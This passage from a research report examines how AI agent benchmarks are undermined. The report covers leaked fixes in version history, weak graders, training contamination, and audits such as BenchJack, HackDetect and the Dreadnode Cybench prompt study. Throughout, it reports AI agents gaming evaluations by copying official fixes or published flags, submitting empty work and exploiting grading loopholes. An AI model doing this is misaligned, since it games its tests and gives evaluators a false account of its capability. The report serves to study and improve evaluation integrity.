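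Other graders check too little. With *weak string matching*, the grader looks for certain words or numbers and ignores the rest. Many WebArena tasks required only that the expected answer appear somewhere in the reply, so a reply listing hundreds of numbers would contain many of the right answers. With *gaps in the evaluation logic*, the grader tests a property that is easier to achieve than the one it is supposed to test. When MLE-bench's scoring program crashed on a submission, it recorded no score, and the next step did not count a missing score as a failure.

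The remaining class is *excessive permissions*. AgentBench gave one of its containers administrator rights and control over the host machine's other containers, though the benchmark's database questions needed neither. Such permissions rarely raise a score by themselves, but they make every other fault easier to exploit.

An environment that contains the answers violates task validity, because an agent can copy a correct answer without having the capability being tested. Most of the other classes of flaw violate outcome validity, because the grader reports success when the agent hasn't completed the task.

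The same researchers built BenchJack, a program that directs a coding agent to audit a benchmark. BenchJack first maps how the benchmark produces its scores, then searches for the eight classes of flaw, and then tries to get the highest possible score without solving anything. It has to run the benchmark in the official way and may use only information and actions that a model would have during a real run. In tests on ten popular benchmarks, with between 17 and 5,030 tasks each, it reported 219 distinct flaws and reached near-perfect scores on nine. The exception was AgentBench. BenchJack's method passed every database question there, but the benchmark's tasks are so varied that the overall score stayed below 90%.

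Most of the flaws affected either one task or every task in a benchmark, so the number of flaws is a poor guide to their effect. One shared flaw can make a score meaningless, even though dozens of single-task flaws may barely change it. The near-perfect scores are also stronger evidence than the total of 219 flaws, because BenchJack demonstrated the scores by running the benchmarks, while the total counts what an AI auditor flagged. But the scores show only what an agent could achieve. BenchJack analyzed each benchmark's code in advance, whereas an agent under test usually has to discover a flaw while working in the environment. How often agents do this has to be measured separately.

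Zhu and colleagues assessed four of BenchJack's ten benchmarks in 2025, using the checklist from *Establishing Best Practices for Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*. The checklist's website gives the share of checks each benchmark satisfied. BenchJack later earned near-perfect scores on all four.

| Benchmark | Task validity, 2025 | Outcome validity, 2025 | Main flaw that BenchJack used, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
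| SWE-bench Verified | 100% | 50% | Trusting untrusted output |
| MLE-bench | 90% | 100% | Shipped answers and gaps in grading logic |
| OSWorld | 80% | 67% | Trusting untrusted output |
| WebArena | 40% | 50% | Shipped answers and weak string matching |

MLE-bench received full marks for outcome validity based on one check, the only one that applied to its type of grader. The reviewers judged that an agent could not easily exploit the metric, which ranks the agent against human competitors. They may well have been right, but the fault was in how the surrounding code handled crashes. For SWE-bench Verified, the reviewers recorded that the agent could not access the correct answers, which turned out to be false.

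### SWE-bench Verified, from release to retirement

SWE-bench, released in 2023, uses bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects. OpenAI wanted to use it to track whether its models could act autonomously, one of the risks it monitors, but found that it understated their abilities. Some tests required details that the bug reports did not contain. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 software developers screened 1,699 tasks, with three of them rating each task. OpenAI dropped any task in which at least one of the three saw a serious fault, which removed 68.3% of the tasks. It released 500 of the remaining tasks in August 2024 as SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o scored 16% on the original benchmark with the best scaffold and 33.2% on the new one.

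The screening mostly looked for faults that make good work fail. The developers rated how vague each bug report was and whether the tests would reject valid repairs. They could report tests that accept bad repairs only in a free-text box for other major problems. "Verified" therefore meant that a competent programmer could pass the tests, with much less assurance that the tests would reject bad repairs.

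Some incorrect patches passed the tests. In one task, a curve-fitting function in the plotting library seaborn failed on missing data. The test covered only points with both coordinates missing, so an IBM agent's patch passed even though it still stops with an error when just one is missing. Zhu and colleagues cite an earlier study, which two of them co-wrote, that found such passes on about 5% of the benchmark's tasks. These passes changed agents' scores by only about two percentage points, but they made 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions wrong, presumably because the leading agents' scores were so close.

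Those passes were grading errors, but a fault discovered later in 2025 was in the environment. Each container held a project from before the fix, but its version history could still include later changes, including the official fix. The benchmark's maintainers had written code to remove the later history, but it missed some. An agent that searched the full history could copy the fix. The developers of the model IQuest-Coder-V1 reported a score of 81.4%. According to *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, the model got roughly a quarter of its correct answers by copying from the history.

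The maintainers then removed the later history from the containers and did further clean-up in early 2026, but this did not fix the copies that evaluators had already downloaded. Jain acknowledges in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that the coding-tool company Cursor was one evaluator still using older copies.

Cleaning the containers also could not remove what models had learned in training. *Contamination* occurs when a model's training data include a test's tasks or answers. OpenAI had warned of this in 2024 because all the tasks came from public repositories. It retired the benchmark on February 23, 2026, in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). For each task, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models over 15 turns to find out what they remembered. In some cases, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce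 the official fix or specific details of the task description. Gemini could do this for one task when given only the task's identifier.

OpenAI also audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4%. In 35.5% of the audited tasks the tests insisted on one particular implementation, and in 18.8% they checked for behaviour that the description did not mention. These were largely the faults that the 2024 screening was supposed to remove. (*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* cites this audit as evidence of tests that accept wrong solutions. OpenAI's finding was that they reject right ones.)

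Tests like these make scores too low on their own, but they can make scores too high when combined with contamination. The tests for one task, from the web framework Django, require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description does not specify. A programmer who had never seen the official fix would be unlikely to guess it. GPT-5.2 added the parameter and wrote in its reasoning that Django had introduced it around version 4.1. In all, the model solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. For those tasks, the benchmark may well have measured whether the model remembered the official fix.

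OpenAI audited 138 tasks that a strong model had found hard, so the 59.4% flaw rate does not apply to the whole benchmark. Epoch AI, a research group, had earlier considered the benchmark's error rate relatively low. But the audit found 82 flawed tasks, about 16% of the benchmark's 500. An agent that solved every task except these would score about 84%. The best score at the time of the audit was 80.9%, which left very little room for a better programmer to score higher.

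OpenAI concluded that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflected exposure during training. It stopped reporting scores, asked other developers to do the same, and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks. The evidence of contamination is strong for the examples OpenAI published, but it does not show how much of each model's score came from memorization. Outsiders also cannot check the audit task by task, because OpenAI published its findings but not its labels for individual tasks (Ganhotra, 2026, *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*).

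In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro, five months after making it. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* had estimated, after a similar audit, that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken. This time the categories included tests that accepted incomplete fixes. Human reviewers chose that label most often for 9.4% of the tasks, while an AI-assisted review put the share at 4.1%. Models could also see the projects' histories again, and The Decoder reported that the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models were copying solutions from them.

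### Why flaws appear late

SWE-bench Verified's containers already included the official fixes when Zhu and colleagues gave the benchmark full marks for task validity. Members of the SWE-bench team said that they had read many logs without noticing the problem, and that only recent models had begun to exploit it. An exposed answer is harmless until an agent uses it, so a benchmark can lose validity without any change to its files.

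Jain found this pattern across successive models on SWE-bench Pro. Sealing off the version history and most of the internet changed the score of Claude Opus 4.6 by less than one point, but it lowered the score of the later Opus 4.8 by 14.1 points at its highest setting. One of Jain's examples, from a related benchmark, suggests how a more capable agent finds such shortcuts. The task was to fix a 2019 bug in jq, a small data-processing tool. The agent first tried to reproduce the bug, as a careful programmer would, but could not because the copy of jq installed in the container was newer than the fix. It inferred that somebody had already fixed the bug and searched for the fix. A weaker agent might have skipped the first step or failed to draw the inference, and so never have found the shortcut.

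Rising scores also change which tasks separate one agent from another. Once the best agents solve nearly all the sound tasks, the unsolved ones are disproportionately faulty, which helps explain why OpenAI's engineers found so much wrong with the tasks that o3 kept failing. Further gains must then come largely from faulty tasks, which agents pass by remembering a parameter name or finding an exposed fix. Scores can therefore keep rising with each new model long after the benchmark has stopped distinguishing better programmers.

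Some of the delay is in detecting the flaws, because stronger models are also better auditors. OpenAI says stronger models have made it practical to search for faults that were once too costly to find at scale, and BenchJack uses a coding agent for the same work. Weak tests in particular may have been passing bad patches for years before anyone could examine thousands of them.

General ability does not fully predict which models will exploit a flaw. Jain found generally smaller gaps for GPT models than for the newest Claude models. Jain also found more attempts to find the known answer when the prompt told a model to keep working without stopping. An evaluator who has shown that a test is sound for one model under one prompt has some reason to trust it in that setting, but the test may not be sound for a new model or a new prompt.

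## How often do shortcuts change scores, and by how much?

Researchers read the logs of ordinary runs to learn how often agents exploit flaws like those BenchJack found. They report that shortcuts accounted for none of the passes on some benchmarks and about two-thirds on one. On SWE-bench Pro, the share ranged from 0% to 73% depending on the model.

### Linking a shortcut to a score

In their July 2026 audit, Shao and colleagues asked whether the test in each run exposed a shortcut, whether the agent used it, and whether the resulting score overstated the capability the test was meant to measure. They call this chain "expose, exploit, mislead", and they want evidence for each link because any one can be present without the others.

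One task in AutoLab, a benchmark of research and engineering problems, asks for a fast program that joins two tables of data. The environment stored the expected number of matches and a checksum where the agent could read them, but the agent ignored both and wrote a real join. An auditor who inspected only the environment would have counted a shortcut that had no effect on the score. Looking only for suspicious actions is also unreliable, since an agent may open a hidden file and use nothing from it, or copy exposed answers and still get zero.

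A score can also mislead when the agent has exploited nothing. On WildClawBench, an agent had to summarise a book chapter but stopped after reading it. It received full marks for an empty submission, even though the harness had marked the submission as invalid. In such a case the auditor has to show that the grading is faulty, because there is no exploit to find.

The audit program, HackDetect, works from a run's saved task description, log, submitted work and grader output. A filter first picks out events that might matter, such as a file read in an unexpected place. A language model then judges each event and has to cite the log entries, file lines and grader records that support its judgement. The program rejects any citation to a record that does not exist.

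Shao and colleagues measure the size of the effect as a gap:

G = S_exploit − S_intended

S_exploit is the score obtained through the shortcut, and S_intended is the score on the same task without it. S_intended has to come from a real comparison, such as a rerun with the shortcut removed. Without one, HackDetect can still mark a pass as misleading, but it reports no gap between the two scores.

### Results from 15 benchmarks

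The audit covered 2,385 logs. The worst results came from Frontier Science, a set of scientific research problems that agents are supposed to solve themselves. Many agents instead found the source paper and copied its solution. GPT-5.5 and Kimi-k2.6 made 480 attempts each and passed 494 times in total. HackDetect marked 331 of those passes (67.0%) as misleading, and the shares were similar for the two models (65.0% and 69.7%).

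AutoLab's figure is almost as high, at 24 positives out of 36, but it counts tasks with an exposed shortcut, whether or not the agent used it. Agents solved several of the 24 without the shortcut, including the table join. In another, the agent was supposed to search for an efficient network for sorting 16 numbers, but it took the shortcut of reproducing a published optimum and received full credit.

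No other set of logs had a positive rate above 21.7%, and five sets had no positives. Four of those five came from internal test suites at Tencent, where some of the researchers work. Five of the sets with positives, including those from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, contained only logs that the researchers had picked because they looked suspicious. The rates for these sets are therefore poor estimates for the benchmarks as a whole, and are probably too high.

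Across all 2,385 logs, 431 (18%) were positive. Excluding Frontier Science, 100 of 1,891 (5%) were positive. The overall rate mostly reflects how many Frontier Science logs were in the collection.

To check the judge, the researchers labelled 53 Frontier Science logs by hand. HackDetect flagged 31 of them, and 29 of those were real cases of copying, a precision of 0.94. It found 29 of the 38 real cases, a recall of 0.76. Since it missed about a quarter of the copying, the true rate on Frontier Science is probably above 67%. (A later section covers how to correct a score for such errors.)

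The precision figure may not hold on other benchmarks. HackDetect wrongly flagged two of the 12 honest solutions in the sample. That error rate barely lowers precision where most passes involve copying, but it would make most of the flags false on a benchmark with almost no copying. The judge's error rate is evidently lower on some benchmarks, as it flagged none of the 820 logs in the five clean sets. But 12 honest solutions are too few to estimate the rate well, and the judge's configuration varied between batches of logs.

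### How large the gaps are

Shao and colleagues found a usable comparison score in five cases.

| Case | What earned the score | Gap (scale of 0 to 1) | Source of the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildClawBench, chapter summary | An empty submission | 1.00 | Rescoring after a check that the submission is valid |
| EdgeBench, grading | A loophole in the grading procedure | 0.859 | Scores published by the benchmark's developers |
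| EdgeBench, feedback | Hidden targets worked out from the grader's feedback | 0.835 | Scores published by the benchmark's developers |
| Causal discovery | Variables listed in a revealing order | 0.621 | Data without the revealing order |
| Frontier Science | Solutions copied from the source paper | 0.447 | Runs on the same tasks that did not use the paper |

These examples show how severe the effect can be, but they can't be averaged into a typical gap. Two come from another team's report, and Shao and colleagues built the causal-discovery case themselves as a probe.

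That case shows that a shortcut may look very little like cheating. Causal discovery means working out from data which variables cause which. Suppose the variables are rain, wet roads and accidents. The correlation between rain and wet roads is the same whichever one is the cause, so the hard part is finding the direction of each arrow from cause to effect. The program that generated the test data happened to list every variable after its causes. An agent that assumes this order only has to find which earlier variables help to predict each later one, which it can do with ordinary regression. With three variables, the assumption cuts the number of possible causal diagrams from 25 to 8 and fixes the direction of every arrow that remains.

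The score rose from 0.018 to 0.639 (G = 0.621) when the code considered only variables listed earlier as possible causes of each variable. The code reads no forbidden file, and assumptions about structure are normal in this field. Someone reading the log would notice the problem only if they also knew how the generator ordered its variables. The benchmark's builders could remove the shortcut by shuffling the variables.

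The probe used a task from MLS-Bench, where HackDetect had flagged none of 139 ordinary logs. A rate of zero can therefore mean that the agents have not yet found a shortcut, or that the auditor missed one.

The Frontier Science gap of 0.447 is the least certain of the five. Shao and colleagues describe it as the effect of removing access to the answer, but it also equals the difference between the average score of runs that closely matched the source paper (0.850) and that of the remaining runs (0.403). If they calculated it that way, they did not block access to the papers, and the two groups of runs may have differed in other ways. For example, an agent that searches persistently may also be better at deriving answers.

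### A controlled test with three prompts

An experiment by the security company Dreadnode comes closer to measuring what would happen without the shortcut. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) tested 22 models on 23 medium-difficulty tasks from Cybench, a benchmark of puzzles from hacking competitions where players must exploit a weakness to find a secret string called a flag. Solutions to many of the puzzles are online, and the agents had web search.

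Each model attempted every task once under each of three prompts. The baseline prompt contained no rule about cheating. The standard prompt told the agent to solve the challenge legitimately, without searching for the solution or reading the flag from the test's own files. The severe prompt warned, "This evaluation is monitored for integrity", and listed prohibited actions that would result in automatic failure even if the flag was correct.

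This produced 1,518 logs. A language model judged each one, a pattern-matching program searched for signs of cheating the judge had missed, the judge reconsidered the disagreements, and a person settled the rest. The researchers then excluded 23 logs from one model that had barely attempted the tasks under the standard prompt. Their solve rate is the share of tasks passed without any sign of cheating, so it counts *clean passes* and leaves out *shortcut passes*, in which the credit came from a shortcut.

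| Prompt | Runs with attempted cheating | Pass rate | Passes with no sign of cheating, as share of runs | Passes with signs of cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 33.0% | 41.5% | 26.1% | 78 of 210 |
| Standard | 18.6% | 42.2% | 36.0% | 30 of 204 |
| Severe | 8.5% | 36.6% | 34.4% | 11 of 185 |

In one baseline run, Claude Opus 4.8 spent about 37 messages taking a program apart. It then identified the puzzle as a known one, downloaded the published solutions, and copied the flag from them.

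Kouremetis and colleagues attribute the whole difference between 41.5% and 26.1%, about 15 percentage points, to cheating. This is a fair count of the passes that involved cheating, but it overstates how much cheating raised the score. When the prompts discouraged cheating, the rate of clean passes rose to about 35%, so some agents had looked up answers to puzzles they could have solved. Using the clean rate under the severe prompt as an estimate of S_intended gives a gap of about 7 points (41.5 − 34.4), though the severe prompt may have changed more than cheating.

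GPT-5.4 had the most inflated score in the study. It passed ten tasks at baseline, but only two of them cleanly, which Kouremetis and colleagues describe as fivefold inflation. Under the standard prompt it passed 11 tasks, nine of them cleanly. Its baseline score of ten was therefore close to the number it could pass cleanly, even though the baseline logs gave little evidence of that. Because each task was attempted only once, the researchers warn that a difference of four tasks or fewer may be chance, but the rise from two clean passes to nine is larger than that.

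Some individual tasks show the reverse. At baseline, models passed three of the cryptography puzzles 20 times, always with signs of cheating. Across the two stricter prompts, they had only one clean pass on those puzzles. Published solutions seem to account for nearly all of the baseline score on these three.

How an evaluator counts such passes can matter more than any of these gaps. METR (2026), which measures how well AI models carry out long tasks, tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task, in hours of human work, that a model completes half the time. Counting cheating attempts as failures gave about 11 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270. Discarding them gave 71 hours, but the confidence interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours because few informative long tasks were left. METR did not consider any of the three a robust measurement.

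### Why earlier audits found much less

In November 2025, Hamin and Edelman of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published *Cheating on AI agent evaluations*, which reports a search of the centre's old logs. Agents succeeded by cheating in 0.3% of Cybench logs. On SWE-bench Verified, they did so by looking up newer code in 0.1% of logs and by gaming the tests in 0.2%. The rate was highest, at 4.8%, on an internal version of CVE-Bench, where agents sometimes crashed a server by flooding it with data instead of exploiting the intended weakness. Hamin and Edelman present all these rates as lower bounds.

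The Meerkat study of April 2026 also looked at Cybench and, according to Kouremetis and colleagues, found cheating in 16 of 464 successful logs, or 3.4%. They conclude from their own results that the problem is an order of magnitude worse than these estimates suggested. But the studies differ in so many ways that all the estimates could be roughly right for the logs they cover.

Reported cheating rates differ partly because they use different denominators. CAISI divided successful cheating by all logs, and Meerkat divided it by passes. In the Dreadnode baseline, 15% of runs were passes with signs of cheating, 33% of runs included an attempt, and 37% of passes had signs of cheating. On Frontier Science, 67% of passes is the same as 34% of all runs. The denominator has a large effect, but most of the difference must have other causes, because with matching denominators the Dreadnode rates on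 Cybench are still 15% against CAISI's 0.3%, and 37% against Meerkat's 3.4%.

CAISI counted a shortcut as successful cheating only if it led directly to the solution, while Dreadnode's judge counted a web search for a puzzle's published solution as cheating even if the search returned nothing. CAISI lists attempts to guess a flag among its unsuccessful cheating strategies and found that every model it checked had tried this at least once, but Dreadnode instructed its judge not to count a made-up flag as cheating. Neither definition requires the agent to have broken a stated rule. CAISI explains in its *Background* that what matters for measurement is whether a solution violates the evaluator's intent.

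CAISI found only four successful lookups of Cybench solutions, three by GPT-5 and one by o3. The older models in its logs, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5, had none. Nearly all of Dreadnode's 22 models were newer than these.

CAISI's agents reached the web through a command line or Python, while Dreadnode's agents had dedicated tools for searching and reading web pages. Almost all the cheating by Dreadnode's agents at baseline involved web search. The baseline prompt had no rule against cheating, and Kouremetis and colleagues suggest that default rules in other evaluations may already have suppressed some of it.

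In CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*, three reviewer models read each log alongside the intended solution and rated their confidence that it showed cheating from 1 to 10. The results include only detections with an average rating of at least 5, and people confirmed every case of successful cheating. This limits false alarms but may miss real cases. Dreadnode added its pattern-matching step because its judge had missed cheating in logs of more than 100 messages.

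None of these studies ran both audit methods on the same logs, so they can't show how much each factor contributed. Results for one model, GPT-5.4, suggest how much prompts and tasks can affect cheating rates. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026) counted attempts to cheat across all runs of AISI's own flag-finding tasks, which came with explicit rules. Every model tested made some attempts. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reported a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. In the Dreadnode study, which also counted attempts over all runs, GPT-5.4's rate was 56.5% at baseline, 30.4% under the standard prompt and 8.7% under the severe one.

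### Why no single rate transfers

The clearest evidence comes from Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), who applied one method to many combinations of model and benchmark. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, they examined 3,810 logs of passing runs from five benchmarks. They counted a violation only if the log showed how the agent bypassed the task, that it did so knowingly, and that the bypass was relevant to the grade. The table gives the share of passed tasks with a violation for four of the models.

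| Benchmark | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | 73.5% | 11.1% | 68.3% | 0% |
| SWE Atlas TW (writing software tests) | 10.0% | 2.0% | 4.2% | 0% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 1.5% | 3.0% | 12.8% | 0% |
| Agents' Last Exam (professional tasks) | 9.5% | 9.5% | 12.5% | 4.2% |
| MCP Atlas (using external tools) | 0% | 0.3% | not included | 0% |

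Fable 5's rate on SWE-bench Pro does not predict its rate on MCP Atlas or Fable 5.1's rate on SWE-bench Pro. Most of the SWE-bench Pro violations involved reading the official fix in the version history. Luo and colleagues caution that access to this history and to the internet may have differed between the groups of runs, so they do not attribute the recent fall to better model behavior. Some samples are also very small. The 9.5% on Agents' Last Exam, for example, is two tasks out of 21.

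These differences can reverse a comparison between models. On the same 70 SWE-bench Pro tasks, Fable 5 passed 52 and the newer Fable 5.1 passed 36. Removing the tasks with violations leaves Fable 5 with 13 passes and Fable 5.1 with 32. The original ranking is therefore unreliable, but 13 passes is not a measure of Fable 5's ability either, because it might have solved some of the other 39 tasks without violations, as GPT-5.4 did on Cybench.

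Even within this audit, the rate depends on which passes are counted. Violations make up 1.9% of the tasks GPT-5.1 Codex passed on SWE-bench Pro. The figure rises to 29.8% with the addition of passes that Luo and colleagues considered unearned but for which they lacked enough evidence of deliberate exploitation. Two of the researchers independently sorted 39 logs into legitimate passes, violations and other unearned passes, and they agreed on 31.

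Luo and colleagues cite METR's earlier finding that o3 exploited flaws in 30.4% of runs on RE-Bench tasks and 0.7% on HCAST tasks. The rate may have been higher on RE-Bench because agents could see the scoring function. *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (November 2026), which studies using a selector model to choose an agent's next step, reports 17 cases of reward hacking in 2,300 passing attempts.

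The effect of a warning also differs between benchmarks. The severe prompt on Cybench cut attempted cheating by about three-quarters. *BAITBENCH* (2026) plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, such as test data that nearly duplicate the training data, and its judges classified 57.1% of the final solutions as reward hacking. Telling agents to keep their results valid reduced this by only 6.2 percentage points, and one model cheated more often with the instruction.

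These studies support the limited claim that most recent models will sometimes use a shortcut when one is available. When a model can find the answer by searching or opening a file, shortcut passes can outnumber clean ones. On many other benchmarks, shortcuts account for less than 5% of passes. A model's general ability and its developer are both poor predictors of the rate. Neither AISI nor Kouremetis and colleagues found a clear trend with capability.

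An evaluator who needs a violation rate therefore has to audit enough logs from the same model, prompt, scaffold and environment that produced the score. GPT-6 Astra had no violations in 96 passed SWE-bench Pro tasks, but its true violation rate could still be nearly 4%.

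## How do faulty environments hide capability?

A faulty environment can also make a capable agent fail by adding construct-irrelevant difficulty. The cause may be a wrong reference answer, a vague instruction, a simulated user that departs from its script, a broken tool, an overly strict grader, or a limit on time, memory or tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes). Some evaluators also count a refusal as a failure. The airline tasks in τ-bench have several of these faults, and the tested models' average score roughly doubled when researchers removed the faulty tasks.

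### Twenty-five faulty airline tasks

Kirgis and colleagues tested 13 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, using a simple scaffold from Sierra. They first looked for tasks that agents passed less than 5% of the time and tasks that more capable agents failed more often than weaker ones. From these they developed a rubric for deciding whether the agent or the benchmark caused a failure. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 applied the rubric to failed runs, comparing each log with the airline's policy and the answer key. The researchers then checked each task by hand and found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks.

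In nine of the 25, the answer key contradicted the policy. Several of these keys expected the agent to cancel a booking even though the customer had no reason the policy accepts, so an agent that followed the policy failed. Another eight had ambiguous instructions, which sometimes sent the simulated customer off script. In one, the customer cancelled a booking instead of asking for a compensation certificate. The remaining eight had database or grading errors, such as a cabin-upgrade tool that changed only the price.

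The score in this study is pass^5, the chance that an agent passes a task five times out of five, averaged over tasks. Kirgis and colleagues estimate it for any number of attempts k as

pass^k = (1/T) Σ C(cᵢ, k) / C(nᵢ, k)

where T is the number of tasks, nᵢ is the number of runs on task i, cᵢ is how many of them succeeded, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Suppose an agent passes a task in 8 of 10 runs. There are C(10, 5) = 252 ways to pick five of the runs, and C(8, 5) = 56 of them contain only successes, so the estimate is 56/252, or 0.22. Simply raising the observed 80% to the fifth power would give 0.33. That shortcut is too high on average, because the fifth power exaggerates lucky samples more than it shrinks unlucky ones.

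The agents' average pass^5 was 20.8% on all 50 tasks and 40.0% on the 25 sound ones, so they must have averaged about 1.6% on the 25 faulty ones (2 × 20.8 − 40.0). Kirgis and colleagues conclude that the benchmark had hidden nearly half of the agents' capability. That conclusion relies on the untested assumption that the agents would do about as well on the faulty tasks, once repaired, as they did on the sound ones.

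Pass^5 is also especially sensitive to intermittent faults. If the simulated customer departs from its script in a fifth of conversations, an otherwise perfect agent passes 80% of its runs but passes five in a row only 33% of the time.

### Can removing failed tasks bias the score?

An auditor who looks for faults only among failures can inflate an agent's score, because the tasks removed will mostly be ones that lower it. Suppose an agent always passes 20 of 50 tasks and always fails the other 30, of which ten are faulty and 20 are sound but hard. It scores 40% overall and 50% on the 40 sound tasks. An auditor who removes the ten faulty tasks and, by mistake, five of the hard ones will report 57% (20 of 35).

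The rubric used on τ-bench was one-sided in this way, because it covered whether failed runs deserved to pass but not whether passing runs deserved to fail. In 13 of the 25 remaining tasks, the simulated customer presses for something the policy forbids. A silent agent would still pass any of these tasks where the correct outcome is an unchanged database. The 40.0% figure therefore corrects only for faults that lower the score.

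The faults seem real. Many are contradictions that anyone can check against the policy or the database, and a team at Amazon separately flagged 24 tasks, including 20 of the same ones. The two lists match on 41 of the 50 tasks, compared with about 25 expected by chance. But the choice of auditor matters a good deal. GPT-5 flagged 35 tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 33, so an evaluator who relied on either model alone would have discarded about two-thirds of the benchmark.

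Removing tasks also changes what a benchmark covers. Five of the nine policy conflicts concerned cancellations, so the reduced set tests cancellations less. Correcting the tasks instead avoids this, though it does not always raise scores. Sierra changed the grading criteria for 14 of the 50 airline tasks in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, applied the new criteria to 800 saved conversations. This reversed 77 results, some from pass to fail and others from fail to pass, and changed the models' scores by between −7 and +2.5 points.

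### Correct work that the grader rejects or never sees

CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can reproduce the results of a scientific paper from its code and data. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reports that Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 42% to 95% in late 2025 with no change to the model. Replacing the original scaffold with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, raised the score to 78%. The same replacement lowered the older Opus 4.1's score by almost ten points, so neither scaffold was better for both models.

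The rest of the increase came from correcting the grading. The benchmark's builders had run each task three times by hand and accepted any answer within a 95% prediction interval based on those runs. When all three runs gave exactly the same number, the interval shrank to that number, and the grader rejected answers that differed from it only by a tiny rounding error. Other tasks allowed several reasonable readings, but the grader accepted only one. After checking by hand, the builders accepted Opus 4.5's answers on eight tasks. They removed a ninth task because the paper's data had gone offline.

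Strong agents lose the most points when a grader is too strict. If it rejects a fifth of correct solutions, an agent that solves 20% of the tasks loses four percentage points, while one that solves 95% loses 19. The best agents scored around 20% when CORE-Bench was new, which helps explain why its builders noticed the errors so late. Only Opus 4.5 has a corrected, hand-checked score on the *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard, so its score is not comparable with the 62% that Sonnet 4.5 got from the automatic grader.

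METR had a similar problem with HCAST, its collection of mostly software tasks. Kirgis and colleagues report that a scoring bug in HCAST understated Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance by 16%. For *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR updated 53 tasks and removed 15, generally because the description was confusing, the task was easy to game, or the scoring had errors. GPT-5's estimated time horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, and one GPT-4 version's fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. METR also added 73 tasks, so these changes do not show the effect of the repairs alone.

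Sometimes the grader never runs. On τ-bench, it runs only when the agent calls a tool that closes the conversation or the simulated customer sends a stop signal. The Generalist, an all-purpose scaffold on the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, often sent a last message and exited before either happened, and the harness recorded a failure. Liu found that the grader had graded only 51% of the Generalist's airline conversations, compared with 98% for a scaffold written for the benchmark.

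Liu graded the missing conversations without rerunning any agent. On the 41 tasks whose reference solution uses the database, the Generalist's accuracy rose from 30% to 43%, which closed a 13-point gap between the two scaffolds. With o3, it rose from 20% to 38%. The 2025 paper on the leaderboard reported airline results only for the Generalist, so its low scores for o3 and GPT-5 partly reflect missing grades.

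Most of the gain came from tasks where the correct solution leaves the database unchanged, so an empty reply would also pass. The tasks that require a change give better evidence of hidden capability. Accuracy on them rose from 28% to 33%, and in each of the 23 newly passed runs the agent had made the required change.

### How many failures do broken tools explain?

Kirgis and colleagues write that tool errors account for more than half of failed tasks in many agent evaluations. One of their sources, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, used GPT-5 to search 1,634 logs for tool failures and environmental barriers. A tool failure could be the agent's own mistake, such as trying to inspect an unsupported type of file. Environmental barriers blocked the agent, as when a browser crashed or a software package was missing.

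| Benchmark | Tool failure: failed runs | Tool failure: successful runs | Barrier: failed runs | Barrier: successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench (web research) | 32% | 25% | 56% | 2% |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 98% | 100% | 44% | 28% |
| CORE-Bench | 90% | 84% | 40% | 11% |

Tool failures were almost as common in successful runs as in failed ones, so they cannot by themselves explain most of the failures. On SciCode, where a run counts as successful here if the agent solved any part of the task, every successful run had at least one tool failure. Barriers are a better candidate explanation, but on AssistantBench the researchers flagged a barrier only if the run ended without a final answer. Such a run was very unlikely to succeed, so the contrast between 56% and 2% largely follows from the definition.

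An agent that hit a real barrier might have failed at the next step anyway. The researchers say that to find out, they would need to save the state of each run at the point of failure, correct the error, and continue from there, which they did not have the resources to do. Fixing the environment and rerunning the whole test is a simpler check. According to Kirgis and colleagues, researchers at Transluce, an AI research lab, improved performance on a cybersecurity evaluation by 10% by installing missing Python packages.

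Some failures come from parts that each work alone but conflict when combined. AssistantBench's instructions are to return a blank answer if the agent cannot find the information, but the scaffold's instructions were to return an answer and mark it as unsuccessful. Some models therefore explained why they had no answer, and the grader treated the explanation as a wrong answer. A model provider may also reject requests that arrive too quickly. If the scaffold neither retries nor reports the error, the harness records an incorrect answer.

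The environment used for grading can also lack tools. τ²-bench has a command that re-scores saved conversations by replaying them in a fresh copy of the environment. Liu found that the command misread four files of telecom tasks and rebuilt the environment without the simulated user's tools, so the replayed actions had no effect. Scores fell by 59 to 82 points, but the command still reported them as ordinary results.

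### Limits on tokens, time and memory

Evaluators have to stop a run somewhere, and a capable agent may not have finished. Folkerts and colleagues (2026) studied this in simulated cyberattacks with many steps. Kirgis and colleagues summarise their finding as a log-linear increase in performance with token use, up to 50 million tokens. In symbols,

score ≈ a + b · log₁₀(tokens)

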